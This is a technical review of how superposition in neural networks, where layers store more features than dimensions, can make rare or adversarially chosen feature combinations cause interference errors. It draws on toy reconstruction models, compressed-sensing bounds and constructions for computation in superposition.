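# Rare feature combinations as a cause of adversarial and out-of-distribution errors in networks with superposition

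## Features, superposition and the claim to be tested

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more properties of the input than the layer has dimensions. This works only because few of those properties are present in any one input. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have argued that superposition also makes networks prone to error. They argue that an input combining properties that rarely or never occurred together in the training data can produce a false signal inside the network, which later layers then use. If they are right, two well-known kinds of failure may have a common cause. Image classifiers mislabel pictures that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, and many kinds of networks lose accuracy on data unlike their training data.

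### Features as directions

A layer responds to an input with a list of numbers, its activations, and a list of m numbers marks a point in an m-dimensional space. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks have often found that a meaningful property of the input corresponds to a direction in this space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, recall a famous case from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in language software: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is roughly "queen". A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that a network represents by such a direction. It may be as simple as an edge at a certain angle or as abstract as French text. If v_i is the direction of feature i, and a_i is its activation (how strongly the feature is present), the layer's activation vector is the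 sum

h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_M v_M

The linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks represent features as directions, does not hold for everything. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites concepts that lie along curves or fill a plane. The argument about interference concerns the features that fit the assumption well enough.

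A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but networks often need more. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give the examples of ResNet-18, an image classifier that distinguishes 1,000 classes using a layer of 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B, a language model that scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from 4,096 dimensions. This is feasible because a high-dimensional space has room for far more than m directions that are almost at right angles. A network in superposition uses such directions, even though they overlap slightly.

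The overlap of two directions of length one is their dot product: 0 at right angles, 1 when they coincide, −1 when they are opposite. A later layer obtains a value for feature j by projecting h onto v_j, and this projection is the readout of j:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summing over every i other than j

The leading term is the feature's true activation. The sum is interference, a false signal from the other active features, each weighted by its overlap with j. A single projection gives only the total, so a later layer that uses it cannot separate the activation from the interference. The sum would be zero if all the directions were at right angles. In superposition some overlaps are unavoidable, and the sum stays small only when few features are active (sparsity) or when their contributions cancel. The number of features active on an input is denoted s.

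Networks can also remove small interference. The ReLU, a common building block, replaces every negative number with zero, which removes negative interference on absent features. A negative bias lowers the input to the ReLU by a constant, so small positive interference also becomes zero. However, the bias also lowers the readouts of features that are present.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = a_1 − a_2. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). When at most one is present, ReLU(h) gives the right value for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) gives the right value for feature 2. When both are present, h is zero and both readouts are zero, just as they are when neither feature is present. At p = 0.01 this happens once in ten thousand inputs, so the readouts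 still account for about 99 per cent of each feature's variance even though they fail every time the two features occur together.

### The toy reconstruction model

Most of the controlled evidence comes from a small network that Elhage and colleagues designed so that the features would be known in advance. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Every number is zero with probability S, the sparsity parameter, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With 100 features and S = 0.9, ten are active on an average input. The network squeezes x into m dimensions, fewer than n, by multiplying it by a matrix W, then tries to rebuild the original with the same matrix turned on its side:

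h = Wx, x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared difference between x and x', optionally weighting errors on some features more heavily. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so the matrix W^T W contains the overlaps between all feature directions, and each of its rows holds the coefficients of one feature's readout equation. The row for a represented feature is (1, 0, 0, …) without superposition and looks like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it, where the small entries are interference.

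The features the network stores, and how it arranges them, depend on the sparsity S. With five features, two dimensions and every feature always active, the network represents the two most important features at right angles and drops the others. At 80 per cent sparsity it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five as a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement of directions the geometry of superposition. It determines which features interfere and how strongly.

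Features per dimension, ||W||_F^2/m, measures the amount of superposition. The numerator is the sum of the squares of the entries of W. Since the column of a represented feature has length close to one and that of a dropped feature has length close to zero, this sum roughly counts the features the network keeps. A value above 1 indicates superposition. The opposed pairs give 2 and the pentagon gives about 2.5. Two networks can have the same value but different geometries, which matters when comparing their resistance to attack.

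### Attacks, unfamiliar data and sparse autoencoders

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually within a small fixed distance of the original, so that the network's answer changes but the correct answer does not. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves the input in short steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and after each step it brings the input back within the permitted distance if necessary. PGD uses no information about features. The toy reconstruction model does not classify inputs, so an attack on it is a small change to x that makes the reconstruction much worse.

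An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the training distribution produces. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) separates semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes, from covariate shift, in which the inputs change. Rare co-activation occurs when a set of features that seldom or never occurs together in the training data is active at once. It is a covariate shift because the combination is rare or new, while each feature is familiar and the rule for the correct answer is unchanged.

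Researchers do not know a large network's features beforehand, so they estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few entries from a long list of learned directions. The number of entries used for an input is its L0. These entries are only estimates of the features, and Shi and colleagues review cases in which one feature appears as several entries. A common type of SAE, the top-k SAE, keeps only its k strongest entries, with k set in advance, so researchers cannot use its L0 at a single position in the input to tell whether an unusual input activates more features than a normal one.

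### Two forms of the claim

All versions of the claim depend on the interference sum in the readout equation. That sum can grow because many terms are each slightly larger than usual (the small-nudge form) or because a few terms are very large (the whole-feature form).

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give the clearest account of the small-nudge form, developing a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues. An attacker chooses a target feature, finds the features whose directions overlap with it, and alters the input to make each of them slightly more or less active, so that every change pushes the target's readout the same way. Suppose a hundred features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target, and the attacker shifts each by 0.05. Each shift adds only 0.005 to the readout, but together they add 0.5, half of what the target would show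 if fully present. The negative bias removes the interference that ordinary inputs cause, but it is too weak to remove a coordinated total of this size. In a deep network, the false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

This account fits the puzzling tendency of adversarial perturbations to look like noise. The features an attacker nudges can be unrelated in meaning to the target, as long as they share its dimensions.

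The whole-feature form comes from Wilkinson and Anley's *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, a study for the security company NCC Group. The attacker looks for a few features that all point partly towards the target, and builds an input that plainly contains them but not the target. If their combined interference reaches the level of a genuine activation, later layers treat the target as present. The altered input need not be close to any natural one, and a person could name its parts by looking at it. Wilkinson and Anley expect such combinations to exist because training penalises only errors on inputs that occur in training. They do not offer this as an explanation of ordinary perturbation attacks.

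The two forms of the claim are easy to confuse because the same words fit both. Stevinson and colleagues write that an attacker can activate features "in combinations natural data never produces", and then study attacks that are small perturbations. Evidence that small changes add up is not evidence that whole features interfere with each other, or vice versa.

Researchers also differ in how much they attribute to superposition. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess what share of real adversarial examples it explains, and noted that there are good theories that don't involve it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that it is the primary cause. Experiments on a small network can show that superposition can cause such errors, but toy models can't establish whether it causes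 most of them in the networks people use.

### Too many features, or the wrong ones together

In both forms, interference may grow because more features are active than the network can handle, whichever they are, or because the particular features that are active overlap in harmful ways. The pentagon illustrates the difference. Its five directions are numbered in order around the circle. Neighbours overlap by 0.31 and all other pairs by −0.81. A bias of −0.31 is just enough to silence the neighbours when a single feature is active.

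When two neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2, are fully active, each has a readout of 1.31, which the bias lowers to exactly 1. The other three stay at zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. When features 1 and 3 are fully active instead, each reduces the other's readout to 0.19, and the bias and the ReLU take both to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, receives 0.31 from each and is left with 0.31 after the bias. The output therefore contains only feature 2, which was absent from the input, even though the number of active features was two in both cases.

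In the whole-feature form, the number of active features can be ordinary, so the error must come from which ones are active. The small-nudge form mixes the two conditions, since the attack disturbs many features and also gives each disturbance a chosen sign. Random noise of the same size disturbs many features as well, but its contributions largely cancel. Comparing an attack with equally large noise can therefore show how much of the damage comes from the arrangement of the disturbances and how much from their number.

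Counting active features is the obvious test of the "too many" reading, but the results so far differ. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that more SAE features become active as typing errors accumulate in a prompt, whereas *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports sparser activity in the final layer as inputs become less familiar. These findings need not contradict each other, because the two studies count different things in different places. Neither count would detect interference between two features.

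A test of this claim has to use the overlaps between feature directions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed such a test for language models in *Adversarial Concept Search*. They estimate a direction for each concept from examples of that concept, compute how strongly the concepts in each proposed combination overlap, and rank the combinations by expected difficulty before running the model on any of them. They also adjust the score for the number of features, so that a combination does not rank as hard merely because it has many.

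The small-nudge form also makes an exact prediction about attacks. In the toy reconstruction model, the most effective small change for raising a given readout is proportional to that feature's row of W^T W, at least while the ReLU is not blocking the signal. PGD should find nearly the same perturbation without being given this direction. Networks with similar geometries should be vulnerable to the same attacks, and vulnerability should rise with features per dimension. This last prediction needs careful testing, because features per dimension is usually changed by changing S, which also changes the data. In large networks, Gorton and Lewis know of no way to set the amount of superposition directly, so they measure it indirectly by how well an SAE can reconstruct the activations.

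The whole-feature form predicts that someone who knows the geometry can build a failing input without fine control over every pixel, and can say beforehand which wrong answer will result. A wrong answer alone would be weak evidence that superposition is the cause, because a network might read every feature correctly and still fail on a strange combination that its later layers never learned to handle. An experimenter has to show the false readout itself, ideally alongside a control in which the same features are represented without compression and the false readout does not appear.

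## Theory: how many active features a network can tolerate, and which ones

A network in superposition reads its features correctly only while interference is weaker than the signal of an active feature. Mathematical work on this condition gives two limits on how many features can be active at once in the same network, one for random combinations and a much smaller one that holds for every combination. When the number of active features falls between these limits, the network can read typical combinations correctly but still make errors on rare ones.

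### Two active features in the pentagon

The pentagon already has such a gap. When features 1 and 3 are fully active, the readout before any bias is 0.62 for the absent feature 2 between them, but only 0.19 for each of the active features. Of the ten possible pairs, the five pairs of neighbours are read correctly and the other five fail in this way. If every pair is equally likely, two active features are therefore read correctly half the time, but a guarantee that holds for every combination can allow only one active feature.

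A different linear readout would not help. The activation vector for features 1 and 3 together is exactly 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. It is also a weighted average of the vectors for three states in which feature 2 is present: feature 2 alone (weight 0.528), features 2 and 4 (0.236), and features 2 and 5 (0.236). The value of any linear readout for features 1 and 3 is therefore the same weighted average of its values for those three states. If all three values are above a threshold, the value for features 1 and 3 must be above it too, even though feature 2 is absent.

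In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compute the smallest number of active features at which such a collision becomes possible for a given feature and set of directions. They call this number the collision frontier. Some weighted sum of the activations, with a suitable threshold, always shows correctly whether the feature is present if and only if the number of active features is below the frontier. Their formula gives 1.618 for the pentagon, so one active feature is always readable but two are not.

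### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

A larger example has 10,000 features, each represented by a random direction in 1,000 dimensions. Every active feature has strength 1, and a feature counts as present when its readout exceeds 0.5. The overlap of two random directions is positive as often as negative, with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. When s random features are active, their contributions to another feature's readout partly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of only √(s/1000).

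| Active features | Interference on an absent feature | Absent features that read as present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at random | standard deviation 0.10 | none in about 997 sets out of 1,000 |
| 20 at random | standard deviation 0.14 | about 2 |
| 100 at random | standard deviation 0.32 | about 565 |
| the 5 that overlap most with one target | about 0.56 on the target | the target |
| the 10 that overlap most with one target | about 1.06 on the target | the target, as strongly as if it were present |

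With ten random features active, the threshold is five standard deviations away, so false readings are rare even though almost 10,000 absent features could produce one. With a hundred active, the readout detects most of them but also falsely detects several times as many absent features.

The last two rows show the effect of choosing which features are active. The five features that overlap most with a typical target have overlaps of only 0.10 to 0.12 each, but they all raise the target's reading, so together they take it over the threshold. Although almost every feature has such a set, a tester who switched on five features at random would see a false reading less than once in a hundred million tries.

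The simplest bound on how many features can safely be active, whichever they are, uses the largest overlap between any two directions, written μ. When s features are active, an absent feature receives at most sμ of interference. Borobia and colleagues use this to prove that the threshold readout recovers every set of s features if sμ is below 0.5. The largest overlap among the 50 million pairs in the illustration is about 0.18, so the bound guarantees recovery for only two active features. This limit is somewhat too low, because no feature has several neighbours at an overlap of 0.18. A rough count of the possible combinations suggests that every set of three is safe and that some sets of four are not. The true limit is still far below ten, a number of active features that the readout nearly always recovers when they are chosen at random.

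A better arrangement of the directions could raise this limit, but it could not remove the interference. For M directions in a layer of width d, Borobia and colleagues give the smallest possible mean squared overlap as (M − d)/(d(M − 1)). In the illustration, this makes the root-mean-square overlap at least 0.030, compared with 0.032 for random directions. Training can therefore reduce the total interference only slightly, but it can do much more to change which features interfere with each other.

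### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee bounds the error on every set of at most s active features. An average-case guarantee bounds the error on most sets drawn from a stated distribution, or the average error over that distribution. Interference grows in proportion to s in the worst case, where all the overlaps between feature directions have the same sign, and as √s in the average case, where they partly cancel.

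This difference changes how the limits grow with the width of the layer. For random directions, the number of active features guaranteed by the largest overlap grows roughly as √(d/log d). If the active set is random too, Borobia and colleagues show that the same readout recovers it with high probability until s approaches d/log d. Widening a layer from 1,000 to 100,000 dimensions thus raises the worst-case limit about eightfold and the average-case limit about sixtyfold. In wide layers there is a large range of s in which the readout recovers almost every combination but fails on a few, and the whole-feature form of the claim is about those few.

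The gap remains when the crude overlap bound is replaced by an exact calculation. Borobia and colleagues computed the exact collision frontier, which applies to the best possible linear readout, for random codes with twice as many features as dimensions. For the worst feature it was 3.2 at 50 dimensions, 4.4 at 100, 6.2 at 200 and 8.9 at 400, growing almost exactly as the square root of the number of dimensions. Small networks trained on a fourth-power error did somewhat better, reaching 10.5 at 400 dimensions. In networks trained on ordinary squared error, the worst feature became unreadable as soon as two features were active. More superposition lowered the frontier. In the networks trained on the fourth-power error, doubling the number of features reduced it from 6.0 to 4.3 at 100 dimensions and from 8.0 to 5.6 at 200.

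Average interference cannot reveal these failures. Borobia and colleagues describe a code that assigns two different features to each of d perpendicular directions. Its average interference is the smallest possible for 2d features, but no readout can tell which of the two features sharing a direction is active, so the code fails even when only one feature is active.

In the worst case, the directions that language models learn seem to allow fewer active features than random directions do. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices of learned directions, 24 from SAEs and 16 from the layers of one language model. For each matrix, they calculated a number of active features at which at least one feature is certain to be unreadable by any linear rule. This number ranged from 13 to 45, and was always lower than for a matrix of random directions of the same shape, by 4 to 40 features.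 The result concerns only the worst feature, so it does not predict how often a model errs on ordinary text. SAEs can also contain directions that the model never uses, and these affect the calculation.

Another reason to be careful with average-case results is that a trained network's active features are not a random set. The theorem for random sets also averages over random codes, so it does not automatically apply to a particular trained code, as Borobia and colleagues point out. In training, the relevant average is over the training data, where some feature combinations are common and others never occur.

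Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguish two definitions of a represented feature in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The strict definition requires the readout of every feature to be within ε of its true value, 0 or 1, on every permitted input. The looser one, which they find in Elhage and colleagues' work on toy models, requires only that the expected error over all inputs be below ε.

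The looser definition puts almost no limit on the error for rare inputs. If an input occurs with probability q, the definition allows an error as large as ε/q. For example, if ε = 0.01 and a combination occurs once in 10,000 inputs, its error can be as large as 100, while a fully present feature has a value of 1. A combination that never occurs can have any error. The two opposed features that share one dimension are a simple example of this.

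### What compressed sensing guarantees

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long, sparse list of numbers from a short list of weighted sums. Reading features out of a layer's activations is the same problem. Gorton and Lewis say that compressed sensing guarantees recovery only under random conditions. If so, the guarantees would not cover features that an attacker picks deliberately.

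The directions may be random, and so may the set of active features. The standard theorems need only the directions to be random, and use this to establish the restricted isometry property. A set of directions has this property if every sufficiently sparse combination produces an activation vector of nearly the length it would have if the directions were at right angles. Random directions have it with very high probability once d exceeds a constant times s log(M/s). Recovery then works for every combination of s features, including one that an attacker picks after seeing the directions. Borobia and colleagues make the same point about a related condition, the null space property, which covers all possible sets of active features.

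These guarantees require a stronger decoder than a single projection. The usual one is ℓ1 minimisation, which finds the combination of features that reproduces the activation vector exactly with the smallest total activation. In the illustration with 1,000 dimensions, this decoder returns the five selected features and gives the target a value of zero, because those five account for the whole activation vector, including the part that lies along the target. The one-step readout computes the target's value without regard to any other feature, so it also counts that part as evidence for the target.

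Gorton and Lewis's remark is therefore right about the one-step readout but wrong about compressed sensing. A well-chosen combination of features makes the one-step readout fail, often while the activations still contain enough information to identify the features. A deep network could in principle use several layers to approximate a better decoder, but the obvious ways of doing so keep a running estimate for every feature, and a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features.

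ℓ1 minimisation, the stronger decoder, also fails in the pentagon. It gives the same wrong answer as the simple readout because feature 2 at strength 0.618 produces the same vector as features 1 and 3 at full strength, with less total activation. Two dimensions are too few to guarantee correct recovery whenever two features are active. Trained directions may also lack the properties that random ones have, and the null space property is hard to verify for a given set of directions.

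### Computing new features from old ones

A network also has to compute new features from those it reads, and interference can corrupt that computation. Hänni and colleagues study a task they call the universal AND. A layer receives M binary features, at most s of which are on, and must compute for every pair whether both are on. The direct method gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

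Their construction needs far fewer. It connects each feature to each of d neurons with probability log²M/√d and weight 1, and gives every neuron a bias of −1, so a neuron fires when at least two of the features connected to it are on. To determine whether features j and k are both on, a later layer averages the neurons connected to both, of which there are about log⁴M. If both features are on, every neuron in this group outputs at least 1, so the readout never misses a true pair and can only err by overestimating.

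These overestimates come from other active features that happen to connect to the same neurons. If j and k are both off, a neuron in their group fires only when it connects to two other active features. This is rare, and the resulting error is at most of order

s³ log⁴M / d

If j is on and k is off, a single further active feature is enough to make the neuron fire. The bound on the error is then usually larger:

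s² log²M / √d

The same bound applies to the excess when both features are on. Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of active features multiplies this bound by four, so a layer must be sixteen times as wide to compensate. The number of active features must stay well below the fourth root of the width.

Which features are active also matters. A false AND can occur only when active features share neurons with both members of the pair, and most features do not. With random wiring, any given input is unlikely to activate many such features. For a fixed s, there are at most M^s possible inputs, and the probability of failure on each falls faster than any power of M. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently wide network has some wiring that works on every permitted input. With that wiring, an attacker limited to s active features cannot break the error bound, even with a combination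 nobody has seen before.

A network with superposition could be wired to handle all sufficiently sparse combinations of features, familiar or not, so superposition does not by itself make every unfamiliar combination dangerous. The proof relies on random wiring and does not show that a trained network has the same protection. Hänni and colleagues prove that random, untrained layers make the ANDs of all pairs of features available to a linear readout, which suggests that such structure might arise in practice, though later layers would not necessarily use it.

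The theorems are also about very wide networks. With 100,000 features, log²M is about 133, so the connection probability would exceed 1 in any layer with fewer than about 17,600 neurons. The powers of s and d show how tolerance changes with sparsity and width, but not how many features a particular existing network can handle.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study the same kind of task and prove that d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features for a broad class of problems, including pairwise ANDs. The same neurons can store many more features than they can compute, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with d.

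They also give a construction that makes no errors on its permitted inputs. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons, sends both of its inputs to that set, and applies thresholds that turn small values into 0 and values near 1 into 1. The basic version allows two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs requires a network larger by a factor of order v2^v log M. Going from two to ten active features raises the v2^v part from 8 to 10,240. Other methods may need smaller networks, but in this one the size needed for an exact guarantee depends strongly on sparsity.

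In Adler and Shavit's construction, a feature that feeds into many ANDs spreads its signal over many neurons, and two such features active together can overwhelm the rest of the computation. The construction includes a special gate to detect this. In a network without such protection, two of these features could disrupt the computation more than a larger number of features that each feed into only a few ANDs.

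### How errors grow with depth

In a deep network, each layer starts with the errors of the one before. Hänni and colleagues note that the errors of their AND layers could grow exponentially if nothing removed them, so they place an error-correction layer after each one.

The error-correction layer works by rounding. It reads each feature and writes the result as +1 or −1 to a small random set of neurons. It then rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number if the two differ by less than 1/3. If no more than two active features share a neuron, their contributions stay within the range that the rounding covers. The layer can thus remove many errors at once, but only if the incoming error in each readout is small. At the largest number of features the construction allows, about d^1.5, the tolerated error is of order 1/√d.

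A network can carry out a computation of almost any depth by alternating the two kinds of layer. The width it needs grows as M^(2/3) s², up to logarithmic factors, where M is the number of features and s is the maximum number active at any layer. For a fixed width, the number of features it can handle therefore falls as 1/s³. The theorem covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s features are active at every layer.

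The limit on active features has to hold at every layer, because the number can grow from one layer to the next. If five features are active and the network computes an AND for each of their ten pairs, ten features are active at the next layer, and those ten form 45 pairs. On familiar inputs, most of these later features may stay off. But an unusual combination could start with an ordinary number of active features and still exceed the limit at a later layer, so counting active features at one layer would not be enough to rule this out.

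There is some evidence that real networks correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on the language model GPT-2 small in which changing the activations hardly altered the output until the change reached a certain size. They consider this only weak evidence for their mechanism.

Apollo Research's post *Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea from single ANDs to whole computations. It packs many small networks, or circuits, into one large network, assuming that only a few circuits are active on any input. When two active circuits share a neuron, they can send it conflicting signals that make it misfire. The construction therefore represents each circuit neuron with many neurons in the large network and averages them, so a few misfires have little effect.

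Apollo Research added a note in August 2025 that some of the mathematics was wrong. The original design let noise grow too quickly from layer to layer. A corrected design gives a clearer picture of how the damage spreads. Suppose that T circuits, each w neurons wide, share a network of width d, and that z of them are active. In the first layer, the active circuits leak a little signal into the inactive ones. In the second layer, the inactive circuits pass this noise back to the active ones. Each leak is small, but there are many inactive circuits, and their noise adds up to an error at layer l of about

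√((l − 1) z T w² / d²)

To keep the typical error small, T can be at most about d²/(z w²). Keeping the error small for every circuit on every input is harder, and the limit becomes

T ≈ d² / (z² w²)

up to logarithms. Under the worst-case requirement, capacity falls with the square of the number of active circuits. Doubling z means that the network can hold only a quarter as many circuits. The worst-case figure is an estimate, since it treats the noise as if it followed a normal distribution.

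Noise returning from inactive circuits begins to affect active ones in the second layer. Experiments on networks with a single computing layer therefore miss the largest source of error, according to the calculation.

The design limits this noise with the flat part of the ReLU. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits has an input below zero and outputs zero as long as the noise is small. Without this suppression, errors would grow by a factor of √(Tw/d) at every layer. With 1,000 circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, they would double at each layer and grow about a thousandfold in ten layers. With suppression and four active circuits, the formula gives an error of about 0.25 at the second layer and 0.5 at the fifth, relative to a signal of 1. With sixteen active circuits, the error is 0.5 at the second layer.

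### What lapses outside the assumed inputs

If too many features are active, the guaranteed bound on the error no longer applies, but the error need not be large. In the 1,000-dimensional illustration, twenty random active features are well beyond any worst-case limit, yet they typically cause only about two false readings among 10,000 features. Exceeding the limit matters more in a deep network, because error correction can then make errors larger. Rounding removes an error of less than 1/3 but turns an error of more than 2/3 into a full unit, so later layers receive a clean signal for a feature that is absent. Similarly, the suppression that kept errors small stops working once the noise is strong enough to switch on neurons that serve only inactive circuits.

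If an unusual combination has an ordinary number of active features, a worst-case guarantee for that number covers it, however rare it is. A network that has only small average error on its training data has no guarantee for combinations absent from those data.

The small-nudge form falls outside the assumed set of inputs in another way. The theorems on computation assume that each feature is either on or off and allow only a small error in each readout, but an attacker can make many features slightly active at once. In the illustration, shifting each of the 10,000 features by 0.002, with signs that match their overlaps with one target, moves the target's readout by about 0.5. With random signs, the same shifts move it by about 0.006. The network fails on the attacker's input because the total error in the target's readout exceeds what the later layers can correct.

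The constructions show that a sufficiently wide network could protect every sparse combination of features from errors caused by interference. The definitions based on average error show that a network can perform almost perfectly in training without this protection. Which case a trained network resembles depends on how training arranges the overlaps between features, which the theory of capacity does not determine.

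## Why training leaves rare feature combinations unprotected

Training minimises average error, so a network can reduce its loss by letting features overlap if they rarely occur together and separating those that often occur together. The toy reconstruction model's loss shows how strongly training favours this, and experiments with correlated features show which arrangements result.

### The loss by number of active features

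Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss of the toy model according to how many of its n features are active. Each feature is zero with probability S, so

L = S^n L_0 + (1 − S) S^(n−1) L_1 + (1 − S)² S^(n−2) L_2 + … + (1 − S)^n L_n

Here L_k is the error added up over every possible set of k active features. L_0 only penalises positive biases, which make absent features read as present. When the single active feature is at full strength, the next term is

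L_1 = Σ I_i (1 − ReLU(||W_i||² + b_i))² + Σ I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, the weight that training gives to errors on it. The first sum runs over all features and falls as the network represents more of them. The second runs over all ordered pairs of different features and is the cost of interference on absent ones. Negative overlaps add nothing to it, and with a negative bias small positive ones are free as well.

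Interference between two features that are both present first affects the loss in L_2, the term for inputs with two active features. When each feature is absent 99 per cent of the time (S = 0.99), adding a feature to a set of active features divides that set's weight in the loss by 99. With ten features, 96 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, so L_1, the term for inputs with one active feature, largely determines how the network arranges the features.

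This dominance also depends on the number of features. With 100 features at the same sparsity, the share falls to 58 per cent. With 1,000, the average input has ten active features, and only about one input in 2,300 has exactly one. The training loss of a large network therefore includes plenty of interference among active features, but any particular combination is rare. If features are independent and each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, a given pair co-occurs once in 10,000 inputs and a given set of five once in 10 billion. With 100 features, about three inputs in 1,000 have five active features, but these inputs are spread across 75 million possible sets. A training run of a billion inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of never including a given set of five.

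Shi and colleagues also compare the expected squared error of dropping one of the two opposed features with that of keeping both in one shared dimension. If each feature is present with probability p, dropping one gives an error of p and sharing gives 2p². At p = 0.01, the error from sharing is one-fiftieth of the error from dropping, and it remains smaller for any p below 0.5. Three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane also cause errors only when they occur together. The network recovers each one perfectly if it occurs alone, but all three at equal strength add up to a zero activation vector, which no decoder can distinguish from an empty input. The error grows with the strength of the features.

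### Which features end up overlapping

Features in real data are not independent, so Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. In a correlated set, the features are either all present or all absent, though their strengths vary separately. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is present at a time.

| Features | Dimensions | Arrangement after training |
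|---|---|---|
| 2 correlated pairs | 2 | partners at right angles |
| 2 anticorrelated pairs | 2 | partners opposite each other |
| 3 correlated pairs | 2 | partners side by side |
| 2 correlated sets of 3 | 3 | right angles within a set, each feature opposite one from the other set |
| 2 correlated sets of 10 | 10 | nearly right angles within each set |

If features that always occur together overlapped, they would cause errors on every input that contains them, so the network puts them at right angles if it has room. Features that never occur together can overlap without causing errors, as long as the overlap is negative. Elhage and colleagues describe the result for the two sets of ten as local almost-orthogonal bases, meaning that each set is almost free of superposition even though the model as a whole is not.

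Fitting both sets into the same space causes interference between them. Ten perpendicular directions fill a ten-dimensional space, so every direction in the second set must overlap with some in the first. None of these overlaps can be positive if the network is to avoid false readings when only one set is present, without help from the bias. If the features within each set are exactly perpendicular, each feature must therefore point directly opposite one from the other set, as in the model with two sets of three. When both sets are present, the values of opposite features subtract. A feature at 0.8 whose opposite is at 0.5 reads as 0.3, and the opposite reads as zero. With all twenty features fully active, the activation vector is zero and the network's output is the same as for an empty input. If both sets are rare and independent, training seldom includes such an input.

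Elhage and colleagues suggest fur, ears and eyes as one such set in an image classifier, and corners, windows and doors as another. The toy result would then predict errors on a picture of an animal in a window. But such pictures are common, and the more often the two sets appear together in training, the more their overlap raises the training loss.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that mutual exclusion matters more than sparsity. Their toy model has 40 features in 12 dimensions, divided into two groups of 20. Each group independently has one active feature on 75 per cent of inputs and none on the rest. After training, features within a group overlapped, while features from different groups were always perpendicular. More than half of the inputs had two active features, so the network had learned to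 handle two at once, but only from different groups. If two features from the same group are active together, they can partly cancel each other.

Some of these unprotected combinations cannot occur. Huang and Hahn give the example of the previous word in a text, which cannot be both "the" and another word. No ordinary input will expose an overlap between two such features, but an attacker who can weakly activate both might still exploit it.

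The data largely determines which features overlap. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), separately trained networks developed mostly the same overlaps when the data had strong global correlations, and largely different ones when it had none.

When a network is short of space, it can merge correlated features. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions to represent three pairs of correlated features, and varied how often the features were active. When features were active 5 per cent of the time or less, all six kept separate directions. Between 5 and 15 per cent, one pair merged into a single direction, and above about 25 per cent all three pairs did. For a merged pair, a and b, the network represents the sum, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference. Splitting up this familiar combination causes an error, because when a occurs at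 full strength without b, the network reconstructs both as 0.5.

### Interference that helps

Overlap between correlated features can also improve readouts. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy reconstruction model on real text. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each input records which of these words appear in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The true features are therefore known, and their correlations come from natural text.

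The network used those correlations. It reconstructed almost nothing when "Beatles" was the only active word, but in real passages it recovered more than half of the word's variance, because related words overlap with "Beatles" and raise its readout. This interference improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation passages that contained the word. A negative bias keeps the related words from producing "Beatles" when that word is absent.

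A readout that depends on context is weaker when that context is missing. The readout for "Christmas" reached only about 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" supplied the rest. The readout for the unit "mbar" depended on words such as "barometric" in every validation passage that contained it, and Prieto and colleagues report that the network could not reconstruct "mbar" in an unusual context. This is direct evidence that rare combinations cause errors in a network with superposition, but here the feature disappears because helpful interference is missing, rather than because other active features add a false signal.

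These results need not conflict with Elhage and colleagues' finding that correlated features become perpendicular. In both studies, related features move closer together when dimensions are scarce. Prieto and colleagues found clear clusters of related words at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, and the clusters returned when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training. Storing every feature at full length requires a squared weight norm roughly equal to the number of features, while projecting the features onto their main shared patterns requires one roughly equal to the number of dimensions.

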